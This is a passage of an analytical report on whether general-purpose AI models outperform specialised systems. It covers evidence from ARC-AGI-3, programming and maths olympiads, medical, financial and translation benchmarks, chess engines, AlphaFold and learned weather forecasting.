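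In July Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders argued in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official set-up was holding models back. The set-up discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, and deleted the oldest part of the record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out again why it had made those moves. When Bigio and Sanders kept the reasoning and had the system summarise old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

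Chollet largely accepted this. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses made for the test or containing knowledge of its format, but allows general settings that any customer can use. ARC Prize now reports results from both its own harness and the provider's. For Astra they were:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's memory system |
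|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With OpenAI's memory system, Astra scored over 96% even on the lowest setting, so its main difficulty in the standard harness was probably retaining what it had already worked out. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* concludes that 99.9% is the score of "an assembled system", whereas OpenAI sells a model. TNW also points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the like-for-like figure was 62.7%.

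TNW is right about that comparison, but its headline overstates the harness's effect. With the same two memory features, Sol reached only 38.3%, even on the easier public games, so most of the remaining gap must come from the model. The features also contain no knowledge of the games, and OpenAI offers them to customers for any kind of work. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, but Hawkins's argument is about complete machines. The higher figure is more relevant to that argument because a general model with general-purpose memory is still a general-purpose system.

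### How unfamiliar the games were

A high score is evidence of flexibility only if the games were new to the model. Developers have been able to study the format since July 2025, when ARC Prize released three preview games. The private games differ from the public ones by design, but practice on many similar games might still help. Anthropic has not explained Opus 5's sudden improvement on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares it with results from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved much less on Witness. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on puzzles of the same type, though his test cannot identify what training data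 Anthropic used.

ARC-AGI-3 also measures only part of intelligence as Chollet defined it. It counts a model's actions inside the game but not its prior practice, which could be enormous for a large model. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on rival definitions of AGI, warns that tests in Chollet's tradition may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. *DiG-bench* (2026), which introduces another set of discovery games, argues that part of the difficulty in ARC-AGI-3 is perceptual and that its underlying ideas are fairly simple. ARC Prize had already argued in *ARC-AGI-3* that perception is not the limiting factor, because the Duke harness succeeded with the same grids.

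These doubts make it hard to say how flexible the best models are, but it would be hard to argue that they are not flexible at all. In March the best models could barely get past the tutorials, and by November three companies had models that finished nearly everything in games the models had not seen. These models still fall short of Hawkins's universal machine, because the notes and summaries they rely on during a game do not change their weights.

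The flexibility was also expensive. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried and $5 more if they finished it, so a person cost roughly a twentieth as much.

### Agents on paid projects

Giving AI agents jobs that somebody has paid for is a more direct way to find out what valuable work requires. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed, in fields such as architecture, product design, data analysis and video production. Each agent received the client's brief and files. Human evaluators compared its work with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

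That result dates from October 2025, before any of the ARC-AGI-3 scores above, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. It is also ambiguous evidence about flexibility, because each brief was new in its details but involved a familiar kind of job, such as designing a product or editing a video. An agent might fail because it cannot inspect a three-dimensional drawing properly or because it leaves a file unfinished. A specialist model might have neither problem, even though it would fail at an unfamiliar game.

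Later results also suggest that a model can become more flexible in games without becoming more useful at work. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave Astra the same overall score at its launch as the model it replaced, TNW reports. Astra did worse on one benchmark that weights tasks by economic importance. Yet the score on ARC-AGI-3 had risen from 7.8% to 62.7% with the same harness.

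IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, the version released in November, did better at office work by OpenAI's own measurements. One test consists of questions about real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. Astra answered 62.5% of them correctly on all five attempts, which is a strict standard and not comparable with a game score. But finding the right figures in a spreadsheet doesn't require working out unknown rules, and the model still could not do it reliably. For work like this, a buyer may care more about consistency than about the ability to improvise, and Hawkins recommended a dedicated machine for consistency.

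### How often work repeats

Whether a dedicated system is worth building depends on how many times the same kind of task recurs. Suppose one costs $200,000 to develop and saves $2 per task compared with a general model. It has to do 100,000 tasks to repay its cost. A large company might process that many invoices in a year. If the system saved $200 per task, 1,000 tasks would be enough, but few architects design 1,000 similar houses. A software supplier can reach the threshold more easily than a single customer because it can sell the same system to many customers.

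The Remote Labor Index cannot show what share of paid work passes this threshold, because it counts each project once, however many similar ones exist. Its sample of freelance projects probably understates how much work is repetitive, because clients often hire freelancers for one-off jobs and are more likely to give repetitive work to employees or to software they already own. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that today's reasoning models will first automate work where companies can gather enough knowledge of the field, check answers exactly and expect a return on the investment. Those conditions also suit dedicated systems, so early successes in automation may be concentrated in the work that least needs flexibility.

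Puzzle games have the opposite bias. They consist entirely of unfamiliar problems, but each game has fixed rules and a definite end, and mistakes only lower the score. At work, people often have to agree on the goal, and a bad experiment can lose a customer. Neither kind of test can sample the uses Hawkins had most in mind, because someone has to think of a use before anyone can write a brief for it.

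The share of work that is repetitive does not by itself determine how much flexibility is worth. If 98% of an electricity company's repairs followed a known routine, a dedicated system might handle all of those, but the other 2% could include the faults that black out a city. The company would have to keep skilled people or a flexible AI system available for them. If it chose the AI system, it might also use it for routine repairs if that cost less than maintaining a second system.

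## Comparisons in language, programming and mathematics

A specialist model is most likely to beat a general one on familiar tasks, because its developers can prepare for them. Researchers have directly compared the two on several such tasks, including programming contests, olympiad mathematics, medical exams, financial questions and translation. Newer general models usually do better, but few of the comparisons are fair.

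### What a fair comparison holds equal

The models' release dates matter most in a comparison, because when a specialist from one year is compared with a general model from the next, the result mainly reflects a year of progress. Computing power matters both in training and in use, since a model that may reason for ten minutes has an advantage over one that must answer at once. The models should also have seen similar data, and neither should have seen the test questions. They need the same tools, because a model that can run its own code will catch mistakes that another model cannot.

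The last condition is the number of attempts. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. The benefit depends on whether the examiner accepts all ten answers or the model has to choose one.

The cleanest way to measure the benefit of specialising is to tune a copy of a general model for the domain, then test the copy and the original under the same conditions. A buyer may care more about how the specialised model compares with the best general model on sale, even if that model cost a hundred times as much to train.

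### Programming contests

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares three of the company's systems. The first, o1, is a general-purpose model that reasons at length before it answers. The second, o1-ioi, is a version of o1 that OpenAI specialised for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school pupils. The third, o3, is the general-purpose model that succeeded o1.

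OpenAI made o1-ioi by training o1 further on hard programming problems and designing a contest strategy by hand. IOI problems consist of subtasks with separate scores, and o1-ioi wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each subtask. The model also wrote test inputs, and the system grouped programs that gave identical outputs on them. It then ranked the groups, using weights that OpenAI had tuned on earlier contests, and submitted programs from the highest-ranked groups, starting with the hardest subtasks.

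OpenAI estimated each system's rating in simulated contests from Codeforces, a programming competition website:

| System | Rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1-ioi, with further training only | 1807 |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that failed the public tests | 2092 |
| o1-ioi, with the full strategy | 2214 |
| o3 | 2724 |

Specialising o1 raised its rating by 541 points, about three quarters of which came from selecting programs rather than from the extra training. The next general model, which used no hand-designed strategy for contests, scored 510 points higher than the specialised version.

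At the IOI, o1-ioi had ten hours and could submit 50 programs per problem, like the human contestants. It scored 213 points out of 600, placing it in the middle of the field. Submitting 50 of its candidate programs at random would have scored about 156. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold medal threshold of about 360. The model had often written a better program than the ones it submitted, but the selection strategy had not selected it.

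OpenAI later gave o3 the same problems and the same limit of 50 submissions, and it scored 395.64. It generated 1,024 programs per problem and simply submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation. OpenAI found that o3 had learned to check its own work by writing a slow but simple program and comparing its outputs with those of the fast one.

This comparison holds the number of submissions equal, but little else. o3 was newer, OpenAI had trained it with much more computing power, and the version that attempted the IOI problems was trained on more recent data. OpenAI said that this data ended before the contest took place and that a search found no copies of the problems. The result is good evidence that a general model overtook a specialist within one generation. It does not show that specialising had stopped helping, because OpenAI did not report a score for o3 with o1-ioi's extra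 training and strategy.

Later work with weaker models suggests that such strategies still help. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 problems with the open-weight general model gpt-oss-120b. Like o1-ioi's, their method generates many candidate programs, groups those that behave alike and uses a ranking to decide what to submit. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a complete process for specialising language models, including invented practice problems, two kinds of further training and repeated correction during the contest. Two years after o1-ioi, developers were still building contest specialists, but from newer general models.

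### The mathematical olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six problems, each worth seven points, in two sessions of four and a half hours. In 2024 Google DeepMind attempted them with two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that too few problems existed in formal language to train on, so DeepMind automatically translated ordinary problems and produced about 80 million formal ones. For hard contest problems, AlphaProof also generated variants and trained on them before trying again.

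AlphaProof solved three problems, including the hardest in the competition, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. People first translated the problems into formal language. Some solutions took minutes and others up to three days, far longer than a contestant has.

A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported scoring 35, enough for gold, on the 2025 problems. Both used language models that read the questions and wrote the proofs in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limit. In its announcement, which *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) cites, OpenAI credited a "general-purpose reasoning LLM". Google used a version of its general model Gemini, though it had also given the model a collection of good solutions to mathematical problems and some advice on tackling IMO questions.

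The exams and years differed, but the general models worked under stricter conditions on time and translation, so they did more with less help. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from generality, since neither company published how much computation it used or a version of the same model without preparation in mathematics.

AlphaProof kept one advantage, because Lean verifies its proofs, whereas mathematicians had to read the 2025 proofs to check them. Someone must still check that the formal statement means the same as the original question, but for a long proof that is much less work than checking the proof itself. As with programming, specialised training continued after general models caught up. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, for example, is about training Nemotron, NVIDIA's family of language models, for olympiad mathematics.

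### Medicine and finance

The best-known medical comparison dates from 2023. In May, Google reported that Med-PaLM 2, a version of its general model PaLM 2 fine-tuned on medical questions, scored 86.5% on MedQA, a test in the style of the American medical licensing exam. OpenAI's GPT-4 had scored about 81% with a simple prompt containing five examples. In November, Microsoft researchers raised GPT-4's score to 90.2% without further training, using a procedure they called Medprompt. They gave GPT-4 similar practice questions as examples, had it write out its reasoning, asked each question several times with the answers in a different order, and used the most common answer.

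Med-PaLM 2 lost its lead to GPT-4, which already existed when Google announced Med-PaLM 2. Medprompt needed several runs per question, but Google had also combined several answers to get its best score. Microsoft, which developed Medprompt, was a major investor in OpenAI. Scores on a multiple-choice exam are also weak evidence of how well a model would treat patients.

In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), Jeong, Garg and colleagues tested openly available medical models against the general models they were built from, choosing the best prompt for each model separately. When the language models received three examples, the medical version was clearly better in about 12% of comparisons and clearly worse in 38%. The rest showed no clear difference. The researchers suggested that earlier studies had found larger benefits partly because their prompts suited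 the medical model.

In finance, Bloomberg trained its own 50-billion-weight model, BloombergGPT, and announced it in March 2023. Slightly more than half of its training text was financial. Later that year, Li, Chan and colleagues ran GPT-4 on several of the same tests in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* On questions that required calculations with figures from company reports, GPT-4 answered more than 65% correctly, compared with 43% for BloombergGPT. BloombergGPT was slightly better at picking out the names of people and organisations in financial agreements.

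GPT-4 came out in the same month as BloombergGPT but probably had a larger budget. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's size or training costs, and most observers assume both were far larger than BloombergGPT's. The comparison is therefore unfair as a test of specialised training, but fair as a test of the cost argument, in which a shared model wins because customers in many fields pay for it.

### Translation under human ratings

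Translation has the best evidence, because the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a public contest every year with new texts and human judges. Translation also has established specialist products. By 2025, however, most entrants used large language models in their systems, usually after fine-tuning, so the contest compares general models mainly with specialists built on other general models.

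Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, evaluated 60 systems. For most languages, professional translators marked the errors in each passage and then gave it a score from 0 to 100. Google's general model Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 of the 16 language pairs that people judged. The table gives some of the scores for translation from English:

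| Target language | Best general model | Best dedicated system | Human translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Chinese | Claude 4: 86.9 | Algharb: 88.4 | 82.1 |
| Ukrainian | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 90.3 | Algharb: 90.0 | 87.3 |
| Japanese | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 85.8 | Algharb: 85.7 | 89.2 |
| Russian | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 83.4 | Shy-hunyuan-MT: 80.2 | 70.5 |
| Icelandic | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 77.6 | Erlendur: 68.3 | 87.5 |
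| Egyptian Arabic | GPT-4.1: 77.0 | IRB-MT: 51.9 | 78.5 |

The best general model was clearly ahead of every dedicated system in 11 of the 16 language pairs, by a count from the full results. The difference was not statistically significant in four pairs, and a dedicated system was clearly ahead in one, English to Chinese. The general models tended to have their largest leads in languages with relatively little text to learn from, such as Icelandic. This fits the idea that training on other languages helps such languages most.

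On automatic scores the winner had been a different system, Shy-hunyuan-MT, a dedicated system from Tencent that came first in every language pair except English to Bhojpuri. Its developers had trained it to do well on two automatic measures of translation quality, and Kocmi and colleagues suggest that this may explain why human judges placed it lower. In Egyptian Arabic it had the best automatic score, but human judges gave it 3.2 out of 100, possibly because it wrote standard Arabic instead of the dialect. When the automatic results came out in August, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that the results might be biased towards systems that use such measures to choose among candidate translations.

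The human ratings have weaknesses too. Only one person judged the translations in each of two language pairs, English to Czech and Czech to German. Gemini ran with its reasoning mode on, and the organisers could not say how much that contributed. A few dedicated models received a generic prompt instead of the translation instructions used in their training, which may have lowered their scores.

The general models' lead was larger in 2024 than in 2023. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reported that the general model Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the winners in nine language pairs, and Unbabel's dedicated translation system, Tower, in eight.

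The 2026 contest also tests automatic scores against human judgement. For *In the Blind*, Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) used seven models to translate 3,277 documents, including two leading general models (GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and two small dedicated translators (TranslateGemma and HY-MT1.5). A program then chose one translation of each document, mainly by an automatic quality score. It chose translations from the two small translators 1,368 times and from the two leading general models 1,437 times, although each of these general models supplied up to five candidates per document and each small translator only one.

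Human judges were less impressed by the small models. The program's results were level with the strongest entries in the contest where it had kept a translation from a leading general model, but up to 17 points lower where it had not. An early version of the program had also chosen about 145 translations in the wrong language, often fluent Russian when the task was Kazakh or Armenian. The automatic measures had rated these above correct translations.

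*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranks the 2026 entries automatically, with GPT-5.5 and other strong general-purpose systems near the top and small open models near the bottom. Machine translations corrected by a person had the best average rank, 1.3, while translations people wrote from scratch averaged 13.3. The paper does not establish whether the corrected versions were that much better or the measure is biased towards text that began as machine output.

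### Tuned and untuned versions of the same model

The 2025 contest also included a nearly controlled experiment, because the Canadian company Cohere had both a general model, Command A, and a version tuned for translation, CommandA-WMT. People judged both in eight language pairs. The tuned version was clearly better in three (Czech to Ukrainian, English to Ukrainian and English to Czech), clearly worse in two, and not significantly different in the other three. It lost by about one point in Czech to German. In Egyptian Arabic it scored 34.6 and the original 74.0, although the automatic measures had preferred the tuned version.

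Cohere repeated the exercise in 2026. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) describes a translation model built on the same foundation as the company's newer general model, Command A+. Cohere trained it mainly on difficult texts because, after the first stage, it already translated over 90% of the documents without major errors. Another model repeatedly corrected its drafts, and Cohere then trained the translation model to prefer the corrected versions to its own.

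| Measure (higher is better) | Command A+ (general) | North Small Translate (tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| GEMBA, in which a language model judges quality | 76.5 | 83.6 |
| xCOMET, a trained quality measure | 81.0 | 80.6 |
| Use of a required vocabulary | 68.7 | 89.7 |
| Long documents | 30.5 | 48.9 |
| Text inside web pages and data files | 73.7 | 93.7 |

The two models have the same size and foundation, so this is a good comparison of specialised and general training. The two measures of overall quality give conflicting results, and the tuned model's gain on GEMBA is hard to trust because Cohere had used GEMBA to select some of the training data and a language model's judgement as a reward in training. The gains on vocabulary and file formats are more convincing because they concern specific instructions. A company translating its website needs correct product names and a page that still works,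 and tuning helped with both.

All these results come from Cohere, and Tom Kocmi discloses that he also helps organise the WMT contest. The comparison covers only systems with fewer than a trillion weights, which excludes some of the leading general models, but it includes two established translation services. DeepL had the highest xCOMET score, 81.8, but scored only 47.8 for required vocabulary. Google Translate scored 68.2 on GEMBA and 80.8 on xCOMET, which again suggests that the ranking can depend on the measure used.

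### Small specialists

A specialist need not be better than the best general model if it is nearly as good and much cheaper. The Tencent Hunyuan Team (2026), in *Hy-MT3*, make this case for their latest translation models. The largest, Hy-MT3-30B-A3B, uses about 3 billion of its weights for each piece of text. The table gives its average score on four sets of translation tests beside those of several general models, with and without a period of reasoning before the answer:

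| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Hy-MT3-30B-A3B | 88.5 | – |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 88.0 | 91.5 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 86.0 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 84.3 | 94.1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.6 | 79.9 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | – | 92.1 |

The general model closest in size to the specialist, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, also uses about 3 billion weights at a time, and the specialist beat it by 17 points. Even with reasoning, Qwen stayed well behind. In this test, then, the specialist does better when computation is equal, but a large general model that is allowed to reason beats it, if the buyer is willing to pay for one. Tencent says its model beats some others that use more than 30 times as much computation per answer, so gaining the last few points may take far more computation.

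Those points are also uncertain. Tencent's score is the average from two language models acting as judges, one of which, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, has the highest score in the table. With a different judge, Hy-MT3 trailed the best reasoning model, Claude Opus 5.5, by only 1.4 points. In Tencent's test on pairs of translations, its method agreed with experts' preferences about 60% of the time, compared with 55% for an average professional annotator and 50% for a coin toss. A half-point lead over Qwen3.8-Max is therefore very weak evidence of better translation.

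Tencent also tuned the model for computer games, where a single damaged formatting tag can stop the game from working. It worked with the team behind its game *Honor of Kings* and reports that the model matched or beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on all the main measures. Tencent's other tests include a newer Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, so this comparison does not meet the condition that the systems compared date from the same time.

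*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), by Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues at NVIDIA, argues that small specialised models suit a much wider range of work. It considers AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps. Most of those steps are narrow and repetitive, such as extracting a date or filling in a form for another program. Sending all of them to a large general model means paying for abilities the agent rarely uses. The paper recommends recording an agent's requests, sorting them into types, and fine-tuning a small model for each common type. The large model would then handle only the requests that need it.

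The NVIDIA paper "Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" puts the cost of running a small model at between a tenth and a thirtieth of that of a large one. It also estimates that small models could take over 40% to 70% of the requests in three open-source agents, but this is a judgement that was not tested by rebuilding the agents. NVIDIA has commercial interests on both sides of the question. It publishes small models, and cheaper agents could increase demand for its chips, but it also sells chips for large models.

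The proposal depends on the agent detecting when the small model has failed. A program can often check the result of filling in a form or writing a database query. In translation, the automatic measures scored fluent text in the wrong language highly, so an agent that relied on them would have had no signal to call the larger model.

### How long specialists stayed ahead

Cohere tested its 2025 translation model, Command A Translate, against its 2026 general model, Command A+. The general model scored higher on both measures of overall quality, by 76.5 to 70.0 on GEMBA and 81.0 to 76.9 on xCOMET. It was also better with long documents and required vocabulary. The specialised model still scored higher on text inside web pages and data files, by 79.5 to 73.7. Some of the general model's lead may come from languages that the older model handled badly or not at all.

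Four of the specialised systems in these comparisons, o1-ioi, DeepMind's olympiad systems, Med-PaLM 2 and Command A Translate, had some lead over the general models of their time. Three lost their overall lead when the next general models arrived, and Med-PaLM 2 lost its lead to an existing general model with better prompting. BloombergGPT had no overall lead over GPT-4. Four cases are too few for a reliable rate, and they probably overstate how quickly specialised systems fall behind, because a general model that catches up with a famous specialised system gets more attention than a small model that stays in use for a routine task such as sorting invoices. The advantages that lasted were narrow, such as machine-checked proofs and the handling of file formats.

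Specialists that developers rebuilt did better. Tencent's previous translation model, Hy-MT2, scored 76.8 on the same four sets of tests, well below Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, partly because it covered only 38 languages. Its successor, released in the same year, covered 102 languages and matched those two models when none of the three used reasoning. Under the break-even rule, a specialist replaced this often can survive on a small advantage if each round of tuning is cheap. The evidence from translation suggests that a firm can keep a competitive specialist for years only by repeatedly replacing it with a newer version.

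## Comparisons in games, science and robotics

Language, programming and mathematics suit large language models because most of the work is reading and writing text. Specialist systems have kept a clearer lead in playing chess and in predicting protein structures and the weather. In robotics, training on many tasks helps, but even the best models are unreliable.

### One method, many networks

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which learned first from human games and then by playing against itself, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games, but it still relied on the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change who is winning. This isn't true of chess, where pawns only move forward. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which didn't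 rely on this symmetry and used almost the same settings for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess).

AlphaZero is given the rules of a game and starts by playing random moves. Its neural network takes a position and estimates how promising each move is and who is likely to win. A search then tries out the promising moves in simulation, which usually gives a better choice than the network's first estimate. Training adjusts the network to bring its estimates closer to the search's choices and the final result of the game, so the next search starts from better estimates.

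After four hours of training, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program that evaluated positions using hand-designed features. In a 100-game match, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Those four hours involved a large amount of computation, because 5,000 of Google's TPU chips were generating practice games. The two programs also ran on different hardware, so the match was not a controlled comparison. But AlphaZero examined only 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million, which suggests that AlphaZero was much better at choosing which moves to consider.

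AlphaZero still needed the rules to simulate a move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which uses a learned model instead. MuZero converts the board or screen into a set of numbers and predicts how each possible move would change them. From these numbers it estimates the best move, the likely winner and any points scored. The numbers do not have to describe the real board, as long as the predictions are good. MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, and beat the previous best system at 42 of 57 Atari video games. It still received a list of legal moves at the start of each search.

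In under four years the method had gone from one game to 60, but the trained models were still specialists. DeepMind trained a separate copy of AlphaZero, and later of MuZero, for each game, so a network trained on chess could not play Go. In 2022 DeepMind trained a single network, Gato, on 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images and stacking blocks with a robot arm. It reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of them, a far lower standard than MuZero's.

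### Language models and chess engines

Language models used to play chess badly. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), only one of the models tested, OpenAI's o3, played better than the average user of the website chess.com. The best models have since become strong amateurs. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) estimated each model's Elo rating, on the scale of another website, Lichess, from 32 games against eight chess programs. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% against them.

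| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| Median grandmaster | 2730 |
| QUEEN (specialist) | 2697 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (general) | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (general) | 2071 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (general) | 1822 |

QUEEN, the researchers' own model, combines a small language model with Leela, a chess network that grew out of AlphaZero's method. It has about 4 billion weights, and the researchers estimate that the leading general models are roughly a thousand times that size. At these ratings, QUEEN should score about 95% against Gemini.

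The ratings of the general models are uncertain. The chessbenchllm leaderboard *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* gives Gemini 3.1 Pro 2178, close to the Princeton figure, but gives GPT-5.6 Sol only 1587. The two tests use different opponents and set their rating scales differently. The top general model on the leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon, released in November 2026, is rated 2243, but it has played only 13 games and the 95% confidence interval is 2038 to 2449. GPT-6 Astra, which finished nearly every game in ARC-AGI-3, is rated 1996.

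Dedicated engines are far stronger than any of these. Nobody has reliably rated Stockfish and the language models on the same scale, but engines passed the best humans long ago, and the language models are still well below grandmasters. On the leaderboard, even Eubos, a little-known engine used as a reference point, has won 63 of its 64 games and drawn the other. General models also cost more. On chessbenchllm, the average game costs $0.35 for Gemini 4 Carbon on medium and $3.95 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on high, whereas Stockfish is free and runs on a laptop. This fits Hawkins's concession that dedicated programs can stay ahead on static tasks.

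Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* describes Stockfish as a "super-calculator" and says that language models rely instead on pattern recognition and intuition. But calculation cannot fully explain the gap between chess engines and language models, because Leela plays at a nearly superhuman level without search. With only 240 million weights, Leela has better intuitions about chess than a general model with far more, presumably because it was trained only on chess.

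Engines have also kept improving, partly by adopting the general method that once beat them. In 2020 Stockfish began to evaluate positions with a small neural network. The new version was 168 points stronger than the previous one in the fastest games, according to the Computer Chess Index (2026). Stockfish's developers report that version 19, released in 2026, gained up to 44 more points, and that a Leela network had rescored all its training positions. Stockfish and Leela are now about equally good at Fischer random chess, in which the pieces start in a shuffled order. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 4093 and Leela at 4080, a difference within the margin of error. AlphaZero's method has therefore spread through computer chess, but it has not produced a general model that plays chess well.

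General models may still be better at explaining chess. Bhaskar and colleagues had a language model rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how well each system used ideas such as forks and pins. QUEEN scored 2.76 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.61, but GPT-5.6 Sol was also the judge and may have favoured its own style.

### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind described in 2021, predicts the position of every atom except hydrogen from the amino acid sequence. It also estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is.

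Much of the design is specific to proteins. Before the network runs, a program searches databases for related proteins in other organisms. When two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often goes together with a mutation in the other, so these sequences give clues about which parts of the chain are close together. The network keeps a table of information about every pair of amino acids, and some of its layers help keep this information consistent. For example, the distance from A to C cannot be more than the distances from A to B and from B to C added together. The last part of the network treats each amino acid as a rigid piece that it can move and turn. The attention layers, however, which determine what information to combine, resemble those in LLMs.

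In a blind contest in 2020, AlphaFold 2 predicted protein backbones with a median error of 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best system. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also covers DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs, and drops some of the components designed for proteins. DeepMind reported that it was more accurate than many tools made for a single type of interaction, such as programs that predict how a drug attaches to a protein. A broader model had beaten narrower ones, although it had still learned only about molecules.

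In 2025 Apple researchers went further with SimpleFold, which uses ordinary transformer layers, has no table of pairs and does not search for related proteins. They reported that it reached over 95% of AlphaFold 2's performance on most measures in a standard test. SimpleFold keeps the narrow focus but discards most of the built-in knowledge, which partly separates the two explanations for AlphaFold's success. The separation isn't complete because SimpleFold learned from about 9 million structures, most of them predicted by earlier protein models, and uses features from a language model trained on protein sequences. The result supports Goldfeder and colleagues, who expected built-in knowledge to matter less over time and focus to keep its value.

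None of these systems is a general model. An LLM could in principle write the coordinates of several thousand atoms as text, but researchers usually have it run a dedicated predictor. General methods have therefore made progress in this field, but general models have not displaced AlphaFold in results or use.

### Weather forecasting

The word "general" has a narrower meaning in weather research. *Deep Learning and Foundation Models for Weather Prediction* (2025) calls a model general-purpose if it predicts several variables for the whole world. Such a model can only forecast the weather, so it is a specialist by this report's definition.

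Forecasters traditionally divide the atmosphere into a grid and use a supercomputer to calculate how air, heat and moisture will move. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, instead learned from 39 years of reconstructed past weather. It produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one TPU. It was more accurate than the main physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on about 90% of the 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and time ahead that DeepMind tested.

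Weather services now use such models every day. In February 2025 ECMWF began running its own learned model, AIFS, as an official forecast alongside its physics-based one. ECMWF reported that AIFS performed up to 20% better on some measures and used about a thousand times less energy. The American weather agency NOAA followed in December 2025 with a version of GraphCast further trained on its own data. A forecast takes 0.3% of the computing power of the agency's traditional model. The first version predicted the paths of tropical storms better but their strength worse.

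Learned models cost less to run than physics-based simulations and are more accurate on many measures, but both services still run the older models. The learned models also depend on physics-based ones. They were trained on past weather that scientists had reconstructed with a physics-based model, and each forecast starts from an estimate of current conditions that another such model helps produce. Physics-based models may also be more flexible, because they can simulate an atmosphere with twice as much carbon dioxide, for which there are no weather records to train on.

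Some developers have tried broader training. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) explains the hope that a model trained on many variables, datasets and tasks will adapt to new uses more easily than one trained only to forecast. Microsoft's Aurora, published in 2025, learned from over a million hours of weather and climate data, and its developers then fine-tuned it separately for several jobs. They reported these results against physics-based systems:

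| Forecast | Share of measures on which Aurora was better |
|---|---|
| High-resolution weather | 92% |
| Ocean waves | 86% |
| Air pollution | 74% |

These comparisons do not show whether broad training caused the gains, since narrowly trained models such as GraphCast also beat physics-based forecasts. Microsoft reported that Aurora also beat GraphCast on most measures, but Aurora has 1.3 billion weights and GraphCast about 37 million, so the difference in size could explain the result.

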